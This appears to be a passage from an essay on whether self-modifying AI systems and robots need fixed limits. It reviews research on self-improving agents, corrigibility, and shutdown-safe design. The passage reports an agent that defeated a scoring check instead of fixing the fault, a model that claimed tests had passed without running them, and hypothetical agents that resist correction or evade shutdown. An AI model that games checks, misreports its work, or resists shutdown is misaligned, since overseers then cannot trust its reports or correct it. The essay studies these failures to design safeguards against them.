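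The archive helped a good deal because it let the system go back to any earlier agent and try again. When each new agent replaced the last, one poor change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them, and the best agent might never have appeared. In a sandbox, where the agents can't affect anything outside, a bad version wastes only computing time. The delivery company can't try a worse refund procedure on real customers in the hope that it leads to a better one.

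Zhang and colleagues ran everything in such sandboxes, with time limits, and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They still warn people who download the code that it could act destructively because of limits in the model's ability or alignment.

### A higher score without a repair

The same team also gave the system a specific fault to fix. When a conversation became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used three programming tasks to score each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this fault, and they hid the checking code from the agents.

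One agent reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the fault. But the run also produced a change that raised the score by defeating the check, while the fault remained. The researchers found that hiding the checking code from the agents made such changes less frequent but did not eliminate them.

The delivery robot that counted a crawl as driving had altered its evaluation criterion. Here the criterion stayed as people had written it but stopped measuring what they cared about, as the X-15's oscillation threshold did. A machine that cannot alter a check may still be able to alter the evidence the check depends on. Designers therefore have to protect both, and a person should read the change when a score jumps. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this possible because its archive records which change led to which agent.

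Three tasks are also too few for a thorough test. They may be enough to find out whether a known fault still occurs, but they reveal little about what else a change has broken.

### When the improver can change too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents followed a human-written procedure for finding improvements and could not revise it. Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

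| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, instructions and order of work | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for finding improvements | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of which agents to develop further | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |

The best hyperagents correctly predicted conference decisions for 71 per cent of papers they had not seen before, compared with 63 per cent for a reviewing program that people had built. The original agent scored zero, but only because its output was in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the median score stayed at zero. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent. With only five runs of each system, the difference between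 59 and 71 per cent was not statistically significant.

The better evidence comes from moving the agents to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on conference papers and robot training, froze their meta agents, and had them improve a program for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the original meta agent had typically produced no improvement. A meta agent from the earlier work, starting with the original task agent, raised accuracy by 62 percentage points. An experienced task agent paired with the original meta agent gained only 10 points.

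This is close to Koch's transfer test, and the result suggests a structural change. Most of what carried over was a way of making improvements, including practices such as keeping records of past scores.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Hyperagents with Gödel Agent, an earlier system, because both have editable improvement procedures. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. Changes made during a task are probably harder to supervise than changes made between tasks, because an approval gate would have to interrupt the work.

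The 2026 book *Agentic Large Language Models* counts it as an advantage that self-modifying agents can keep improving without boundaries set by fixed algorithms. The *Hyperagents* experiments loosened those boundaries but kept some. According to the researchers, keeping the scoring and selection fixed makes the system safer and more stable but limits how far it can modify itself. They have tried letting it change the selection, with preliminary results, and consider letting it change the scoring a promising next step. That might speed up progress, but a rising score would then no longer show that anything had improved.

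### Which parts stay out of reach

An assistant should not be free to edit its whole harness, because the harness includes the permissions, approval steps and logs. Wei and colleagues place the final assessment outside the editable part, including the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result. An assistant may revise its own provisional checks, such as rereading an email before sending it, but not the assessment that decides whether a new version is better. Keeping the records outside the editable part protects the evidence as well as the check. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a system can still game the assessment under this arrangement.

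Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, tested a stricter division, in which people set a fixed policy before a run begins. The policy states the goal, the permitted tasks, the test set, the budget and the conditions for releasing a result. The program calculates a hash of the policy, similar to the checksum on an industrial arm, and compares it with the recorded hash before every stage of the work.

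The machine can only choose changes from a catalogue that people wrote, up to two per round or one while it is idle. It names the change, and trusted code sets the size and keeps the result within a permitted range. For the refund assistant, this would be like choosing "ask for more evidence" from a list without deciding how much more to ask for.

In Ma and Wu's simulation, a robot learning to fold shirts reached its target in all 50 runs with changes from the catalogue during each round, and never without them. This shows that a pinned policy can leave room for useful adaptation, but not how much, since Ma and Wu had tuned the simulator so that the catalogue could reach the target. The hashes reveal a local alteration, but a program with enough access to rewrite the entire history could calculate new hashes to match.

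Permissions need the same separation. Wei and colleagues recommend that creating a new capability should never give an assistant the authority to use it. Suppose the assistant writes a tool that pays 200 refunds at once. If its permission covers refunds up to 100 euros each and 2,000 euros a day, the new tool should not change either limit. The payment system has to enforce both, because the assistant could leave them out of the tool it writes. The daily limit matters because 200 refunds of 100 euros each would total 20,000 euros.

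A skill can also gain authority when one assistant shares it with another. If the assistant shares its bulk-payment tool with an accounts department assistant that is allowed to pay suppliers up to 50,000 euros, the same code can do far more damage. Permissions that expire after each task reduce this risk. Wei and colleagues leave open how to test combinations of new parts and how to withdraw permissions when the parts that depend on them change.

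A protected policy is of little use if the assistant has stopped responding to corrections. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying system must stay teachable as well as behave acceptably now. In their example, a system learns from both success at its task and people's corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. It may keep improving at the task while each correction has less effect. Ordinary tests would miss this because they measure the system's current behavior. Wang and colleagues propose testing how strongly the system still responds to a batch of corrections. They support the argument with a small synthetic study, which is a reason to run such a test but not yet evidence that deployed assistants have the problem.

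### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring an assistant's previous version may not fully undo a bad change, just as deleting the delivery robot's shortcut would leave its delivery times wrong. While a faulty refund instruction was active, the assistant may have written notes based on it, and perhaps a new skill based on the notes.

Tallam tested what happens when people restore only the part they can easily see. The assistant's original self-description told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In two of the four conditions, the assistant also had a memory from a series of conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence. The harness let the assistant decide which of those conversations to store.

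The assistant then gave advice on five ambiguous business tasks: installing a security patch with incomplete information, handling a suspicious payment, communicating about a data breach, approving a supplier's contract and releasing an urgent software fix. A second language model scored the answers.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
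|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Built up under the edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original again | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory, the score was still 3.4 points above the control:

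share of the shift that remained = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the change in behaviour had survived, although the self-description had returned to normal. The figure depends on the measure. The same calculation gives 0.65 for how strongly the answers favoured immediate action and 0.94 for thoroughness.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and it is very small. It used one family of models for both the assistant and the judge. All the averages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each was calculated from a single answer per task. If so, one point less on one task would lower the ratio from 0.68 to 0.64.

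A more serious weakness is that no condition let an assistant with the original description build up a memory with the same users. Such an assistant might have stored the same preferences and become more decisive too. The shift would then come from what the users wanted, and the memory would be working as intended. So the experiment supports the claim that stored memory can outweigh a restored instruction, but it doesn't show that the edited description had a lasting effect.

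Tallam followed it with a pilot of ten tasks and 240 answers on two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. A program, not a judge, measured how far each answer differed in meaning from the control answer. After the original description was restored, 78 and 80 per cent of the difference remained. The pilot's memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. But almost any change to what a model reads will change its wording, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate this effect from one specific to memory.

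Whatever the exact ratio, anyone who withdraws an instruction should also examine what the assistant stored while the instruction was in force, and then test the assistant's behaviour, not just read its files. Wei and colleagues likewise want recovery to include skills, memories and temporary copies derived from the faulty version. If other teams have adopted the faulty skill, someone has to find those teams too.

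None of this undoes effects outside the software. Suppose a faulty refund procedure pays 500 customers 40 euros each by mistake. Restoring the old procedure takes a minute, but the 20,000 euros are gone until the customers send them back. A daily limit of 2,000 euros would have stopped the loss at a tenth of that. An email that contains somebody's address is worse, because a spending limit doesn't prevent it and nobody can make the recipient forget the address. Wei and colleagues give similar examples from other fields, such as a robot that has already injured someone and a patient whose time for treatment has passed.

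Recovering from a crash can cause a system to repeat an action. Ma and Wu deliberately crashed their simulated system 240 times and restarted it. Every run reached the correct final result, but in 30 of them the restarted program had sent one planning request twice. This was harmless in a simulator, but if the request had issued a refund, the customer would have received two, and a check of the final result might not have revealed the error.

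As with the pictures from the robot's camera, the safeguard has to take effect before the harm is done. The company's payment system could hold any refund above 100 euros until an employee approves it, and reject a second payment with the same case number. Both rules would still apply if the assistant rewrote its refund procedure, restored an old one or restarted after a crash, as long as it could not edit the payment system or create a new case number.

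## Whether a self-repairing machine needs fixed limits

A machine that cannot change a limit, as the assistant cannot change the payment system's rules, also cannot correct that limit if it is wrong. Some writers think a rational machine would protect its own goals without outside limits, and others think no limit can last, whatever engineers do.

### The argument from the altered check

The main argument for fixed limits is short:

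1. A machine that can change everything about itself can change the check that judges its changes.
2. Nobody can rely on an altered check to reveal its own alteration.
3. So if people want to rely on the machine's checks, at least one check has to lie out of its reach.

Suppose the delivery robot tests its brakes every morning and passes if it stops from 1 metre per second within 0.3 metres. After several failures, a repair routine raises the limit to 0.6 metres. The robot now passes with less than half its original braking power, and its records show a normal result each morning. A second test could compare the limit with its factory value, but the routine may be able to change that stored value too.

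Suber (2002) makes a similar point in *Saving Machines From Themselves* about Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. A machine that can revise its own code can free itself from the laws unless something already limits its power to revise. The laws themselves would be such a limit if they prevented their own repeal.

An altered check sometimes causes an obvious failure, such as a crash. But relying on such failures to reveal alterations would be unwise, because the alterations that last longest tend to be the ones that produce good-looking results.

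A robot with two safety tests that check each other still needs a fixed part, though that part can be very small. Suppose the brake test looks for changes in the speed test, and the speed test looks for changes in the brake test. If the robot can change only one test at a time, the unaltered test catches the change, but if it can change both at once, neither test catches anything. Something the robot cannot alter therefore has to prevent it from changing both at once.

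The argument doesn't show which check to protect, or that a protected check will work. On the X-15-3, the gain changer couldn't alter the oscillation threshold, but the threshold still failed to protect the aeroplane.

### How long a criterion has to hold

Koch defends a weaker requirement, "local evaluative closure", under which the criterion for judging a change must stay stable during that judgement but may change afterwards. The delivery robot could judge a new driving rule by one standard on Monday, revise the standard on Tuesday and use the revised one on Wednesday.

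If a machine can replace the standard it uses to judge changes to itself, it needs some standard for approving the replacement. If the old standard approves the new one, the new one depends on the old. If some other standard approves it, somebody has to explain what that standard is and how it relates to the old one. Koch calls this problem the "evaluative lock" and describes three ways in which a criterion can still change. The surroundings can shift it without anyone deciding to change it. A person or machine can commit to an experience without being able to foresee how it will affect their standards. Or a machine can try out the change on an isolated copy of itself and judge the result by its old criterion.

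Testing a change on a copy works well for a driving rule but less well for a criterion. Suber imagines a machine, Hal 1.0, that tries a change on a copy, Hal 1.1. Each version may conclude that the other should be erased, and the test cannot show which is right.

A criterion that is fixed only during each judgement can also drift between judgements. Suber describes a machine that changes its code to pursue one desire and ends up with another, which then leads to a third. He calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason why it should stop or why the new desires should all be harmless to others. A delivery robot might begin by counting parcels that reached the right person. It could then switch to counting parcels left at the right address, which is easier to measure and gives nearly the same result, and later to counting parcels left in the right street. The robot could find each new standard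 acceptable under the previous one, even though the last would be unacceptable under the first.

So Koch's point shows that no criterion has to be permanent. But Koch also notes that any guarantee about self-modification holds only relative to something that stays stable while the judgement lasts. A guarantee that covers ten years of changes therefore needs either a criterion that lasts ten years or somebody outside the machine who judges each change to the criterion. A fixed limit allows for an outside judge, because people can still change it. For example, the robot's owner could revise the brake test every month, using measurements that do not come from the robot.

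### An agent that guards its own goals

Outside limits might be unnecessary if the machine had its own reason to leave its goals alone. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their utility function, the formula by which they score outcomes. A robot that scores outcomes by the number of parcels delivered would deliver fewer if it stopped scoring them, so the change scores poorly under its current formula. Omohundro expects almost all such systems to protect their utility functions, but also discusses exceptions that would want to change theirs.

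Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their agents add up the utility they expect at each future step, with later steps counting for less:

value = u₁ + γ × u₂ + γ² × u₃ + …

Each u lies between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ at 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. Suppose the delivery robot expects a utility of 0.6 every day if it carries on as before, which gives a value of 6. It then discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that scores every day as 1, whatever happens. Its later versions would then have no reason to deliver anything.

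Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how each calculates the value of such a change. A policy here is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it uses to predict its later actions | Value of carrying on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | The current or the future one | 6 | 10 |
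| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly predicts that it would go on delivering, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption, which matters because an agent that breaks ties at random might otherwise choose a harmful change.

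Perfect choice is a demanding condition. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short of it. Suppose the robot accepts any action whose value is within 0.1 of the best. A change that makes it worthless from 44 days ahead would destroy 10 points of value on that day, but because of the discount it costs only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, today. That is within the tolerance, so the robot may accept it. In general,

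greatest possible loss at step t = ε / γ^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

where ε is the tolerance. With these numbers the robot could have lost about 1 point of value by step 23 and all 10 by step 45. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does much better. If the error is at most 0.05 per step, the agent loses no more than 1 point out of 10, however long it runs.

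These are worst cases for agents that can modify themselves without restriction and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. But every real machine chooses imperfectly, so a mathematical guarantee for perfect agents is a poor reason to leave out a speed circuit.

The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that would not change its goal of winning but might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Omohundro expects advanced systems to protect their measurements of utility from corruption as well, but the theorem does not imply this.

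### A wrong goal, faithfully kept

Guarding a goal is dangerous if the goal is wrong. Suppose the engineers gave the robot a utility function that counts only punctual deliveries, then notice that it speeds past schools. If they tried to correct the function, a realistic agent would resist, because slowing down near schools would mean fewer punctual deliveries. It would use the same reasoning to protect its goal from accidental changes.

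In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They looked for a utility function that would let people switch an agent off without giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

Everitt and colleagues write that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want. They add that it may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. A damaged robot would be seriously limited if it stopped exploring, because it may have to try several bad gaits before it finds a good one.

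An agent that guards its goals still needs an outside limit that preserves people's ability to correct it. A fixed limit can do this without the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent cannot bypass it.

### What speaks against fixed limits

Damage can make the assumptions behind a fixed limit false, as it did for the robot that hit the wall because its brake had weakened. The robot could have measured its new braking distance within seconds, while a technician might take days to arrive.

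Designers can set fixed limits on quantities that damage does not change. A weak brake alters the distance a robot needs to stop, but not how hard a blow a pedestrian can survive. The permitted collision force can therefore stay fixed while a separate estimate of braking distance adapts. This approach works well for brakes but is less useful for damage that nobody foresaw, because designers may not know which of their assumptions will still hold.

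Limits can also block a repair the machine needs. Suppose a circuit cuts a robot's motors whenever it tilts by more than 20 degrees, because the robot could fall on someone. The robot loses a wheel on a level crossing and comes to rest at 22 degrees. It could still drive clear of the track on its other five wheels, but the circuit keeps the motors off and leaves it in the path of the next train.

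The designers could have written an exception into the circuit that allows a tilt of up to 30 degrees at 0.2 metres per second for half a minute, which is enough to travel six metres. But nobody can write an exception for every emergency, so a fixed limit will sometimes prevent the right action. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong action would cost. A limit does more good than harm if

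p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the share of overrides that would be mistakes, H is the average harm of a mistaken override and B is the average benefit of a justified one. Suppose one override in ten would be a mistake and each justified override saves a robot worth 20,000 euros. The limit is then worth keeping only if a mistake costs more than 180,000 euros on average. In a sealed mine with nobody inside, it probably would not, so the robot should be free to override the limit. On a busy street, it could easily cost more than that. The weak point of this calculation is p, because the fault that creates the need for an override may also distort the robot's picture of the situation.

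Another objection is that limits on change require a distinction between learning and self-modification, and nobody has drawn a clear one. Koch's answer depends on what one counts as part of the system. Everitt and colleagues do not count it as self-modification when a learning program adjusts how it chooses actions, because the program still follows a single policy that takes its whole history into account. Tětek and colleagues add that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent that is part of its surroundings. A robot that writes "avoid Mill Lane" on a whiteboard at the depot and reads it every morning has changed its behaviour without altering anything inside itself.

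Engineers can avoid most of this problem by listing the protected components. "The robot cannot write to this chip" is clear whether or not the whiteboard counts as part of the robot. The objection still partly holds, because the robot might copy the chip's program into ordinary memory and run an altered version there. That does no harm as long as only the protected chip can send commands to the motors, so the limit has to cover the path to the motors as well as the chip.

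### Limits that people discover late

In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) considers communities of AI systems that keep improving themselves, and asks which of their properties should remain true through every change. He calls these properties invariants and argues that nobody can write them down once and keep them fixed. In his view, the systems will have to discover and refine them gradually, together with humans and everyone else affected, and many invariants will hold only approximately.

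This is plausible even for simple machines, whose designers often learn from an accident what they should have forbidden. But Bukatin partly answers the objection by requiring that the process of choosing invariants be fair and stay fair. He warns that a rigged process may be as bad as having none. If a robot could rewrite the procedure by which people and machines agree on new limits, the agreement would be worth little. Some part of the procedure therefore has to be beyond any single participant's power to change, even if every limit it produces can be revised.

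The objection is harder to answer if machines become too complex for people to judge their limits. Bukatin thinks superintelligent systems are unlikely to keep enforcing human-centred invariants. He hopes instead for more general invariants from which human safety would follow, and has considered an approach based on individual rights. He presents this as a sketch for future research, and engineers cannot yet build anything from it.

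His practical suggestions are more immediately useful. Engineers can run a new component slowly at first, install it in only a few machines, and keep some older versions running unchanged. A company with 500 delivery robots could let five of them use a new driving rule for a month. If the rule turned out to be dangerous, people would have time to notice before it affected the other 495.

### Suber on the machine's freedom

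Suber asks whether fixed limits are fair to the machine, whereas the objections above concern whether they work. He imagines a future machine that is a person by any reasonable test and can read and rewrite its own code, and argues that anyone who limits its freedom has to justify doing so. He accepts preventing harm to others as a sufficient reason, but regards preventing the machine from harming itself as paternalism, which is much harder to justify towards a competent adult.

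Suber distinguishes shallow changes, like the effect of coffee on a person, from deep ones, like brain surgery. A programmable machine can make deep changes with perfect precision, down to a single character of its code, but it may not know which character to alter to learn languages faster or tell funnier jokes. A mistake could cause severe, immediate damage and leave the machine unable to understand or undo it. This supports the argument from the altered check, because the damage may disable the part of the machine that would have detected it.

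Suber does not decide whether such a machine should be free to take the risk. Its greater freedom is a reason to leave it alone, but its greater vulnerability is a reason to intervene. He suggests safeguards that the machine could accept in advance, such as changes that expire after a set time, or a backup and a "living will" that authorizes people to restore it. The same idea could apply to a machine that is not a person, such as a delivery robot. A new driving rule for the robot might expire after an hour unless a technician confirms it, but the rule must not be able to affect the timer.

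The question of fairness does not arise for machines that are not persons. Suber writes that if a self-modifying machine is flying our aeroplane, the easy way to protect ourselves is to make it incapable of modifying itself. If it needs to modify itself in order to learn, people must ensure that it does not disable itself in a way, or at a time, that would harm others. He also suggests that people can recognize a machine that deserves more respect when it demands the right to modify itself and rebels if they refuse for its own good. This test looks weaker than it did in 2002, because a language model can produce such a demand by imitating its training texts.

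### The claim that no limit can last

An opposing view is that fixed limits are too weak. The essay *Designing for perpetual control* compares a safe machine that learns for ever with a perpetual motion machine. Each time the machine modifies itself, many next states are possible, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the paths through them are safe. Given enough time, the essay argues, the machine will end up on an unsafe path. Engineers can build in corrections, but the machine's interactions with the world will wear these down, as friction wears down a wheel meant to turn for ever.

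Whether "enough time" leads to disaster depends on how the risk changes. As with the errors of an approval gate, a constant yearly risk makes disaster almost certain eventually, while a risk that shrinks fast enough can stay small in total. The essay gives no measurement to show which pattern to expect. Nor does any accepted law of control correspond to the conservation of energy. *The Control Problem*, a related essay, concedes that safe control could prove possible, as flying machines and moon rockets did after once seeming impossible.

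Critics have offered other replies, though neither side has proved its case. One reader of *Designing for perpetual control* pointed out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to us. Another objection, in a discussion of *The Control Problem*, is that a powerful machine with good goals would steer events rather than leave them to chance. The answer there was that this assumes the ability in dispute, since steering requires feedback from the world and the essay denies that such feedback can be good enough.

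The comparison with perpetual motion supports using fixed limits in a delivery robot. A limit can last as long as somebody outside the machine inspects and repairs it, just as a wheel can keep turning as long as somebody supplies energy. *Limits to Control* restricts its claim, by definition, to fully autonomous AI over the long term, where no such help would be available. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid building machines that nobody can inspect, and to inspect the others regularly.

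### A failing safety sensor

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop for anything within half a metre, and its distance sensor starts to read 20 per cent too high. A person half a metre away now appears to be 0.6 metres away, so the robot keeps moving. Its repair routine notices that the robot has driven 10 metres towards a wall, according to its wheels, but the sensor reading has fallen by 12 metres. The routine could correct the sensor by dividing every reading by 1.2.

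A strict fixed limit would forbid this repair because the sensor's calibration is part of the check. That would preserve the error and leave people in danger. The objection from unforeseen damage is most convincing here, because the robot has identified a real fault and a way to fix it.

But the same routine would sometimes make things worse. On ice, the wheels might slip and count 10 metres while the robot covers only 8. An accurate sensor's reading would fall by 8 metres, and the routine would treat the sensor as reading too low and multiply every reading by 1.25. A person 0.4 metres away would then appear to be 0.5 metres away. The disagreement alone does not show whether the sensor or the wheels are at fault.

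Protecting a machine's goal from change does not settle whether it needs fixed limits either. A robot whose goal is to avoid collisions has a reason to keep its distance sensor accurate, but one whose goal is to avoid readings below half a metre has a reason to make the sensor read high. The theorem about realistic agents does not rule that out.

Koch's requirement suggests a better arrangement. The judgement needs a standard that stays stable while the judgement is being made and does not depend on the sensor or the wheels, such as two marks on the depot floor a known distance apart. Until the robot reaches the marks, it can calculate both the original and the corrected reading and use the smaller one. With the faulty sensor, it uses the corrected reading of 0.5 metres instead of 0.6. On ice, it uses the original reading of 0.4 metres instead of 0.5. The repair can then only tighten the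 limit, as with the estimate of the robot's brakes.

The rule about the smaller reading is fixed, but the calibration can change. If the sensor does read too low, the robot will therefore stop too early until somebody approves the correction. The rule also does not cover every fault. If the sensor no longer detects dark clothing, rescaling its readings does not help, and the robot has to stop. If the sensor reads 20 per cent too high while the wheels slip by about 17 per cent, the two errors cancel out, and only a regular outside inspection, not the routine, would find the fault.

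### A machine that treats being switched off as damage

Now suppose the robot's fault detector reports damage whenever the motors lose power, which is sensible because a loose cable has that effect. The stop button also cuts power, so when a pedestrian presses it, the detector reports a fault. The repair routine then finds an open relay and closes it, and the robot drives on.

This robot can counteract a shutdown without a drive for self-protection or any idea of what switching off means. A maintenance program can do the same if it restarts every process that ends and cannot distinguish a crash from an administrator's command to stop.

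The argument from the altered check helps little here, because nobody has altered the check. The detector works as designed, but its definition of damage is wrong. If the robot couldn't change that definition, the mistake would remain until people found it. Letting the robot revise the definition would not be much better, because every successful shutdown is a failure to repair by the robot's own criterion, and a realistic agent would defend that criterion.

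People therefore have to correct the definition so that a stop button or a shutdown by an authorized person does not count as a fault, but they must avoid overcorrecting. Suppose the repair routine tries to maximize a health score, and a robot with a broken wheel scores 0.8. If "switched off" scores 1, the routine can raise the score fastest by switching the robot off, perhaps on a level crossing. The routine will instead act to prevent shutdown if "switched off" scores 0. This is a small version of the problem that Soares and colleagues could not solve in general. For a simple robot, the designers can avoid it by leaving shutdown out of the score and having the repair routine end when the button is pressed.

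That correction is software, so a later repair might undo it. The button should therefore also physically cut power to both the motors and the repair computer, through a relay that the robot cannot close. On a modular robot, it has to cut power in every module that carries a battery. This limit works even if the definition of damage is still wrong.

A shutdown button works only if somebody can reach it. Suppose a self-repairing robot also learns to predict faults, and nearly all its power losses have happened in the service bay, where technicians switch it off. A routine that avoids predicted faults could then choose routes that stay away from the bay. The robot would have changed only its routes and left the shutdown relay intact, but the technicians would have to go out and catch it. To prevent this, the designers would have to exclude deliberate shutdowns from the data the robot uses to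 predict faults. They would also have to require the robot to return for inspection by a fixed date or lose power where it can safely stop.
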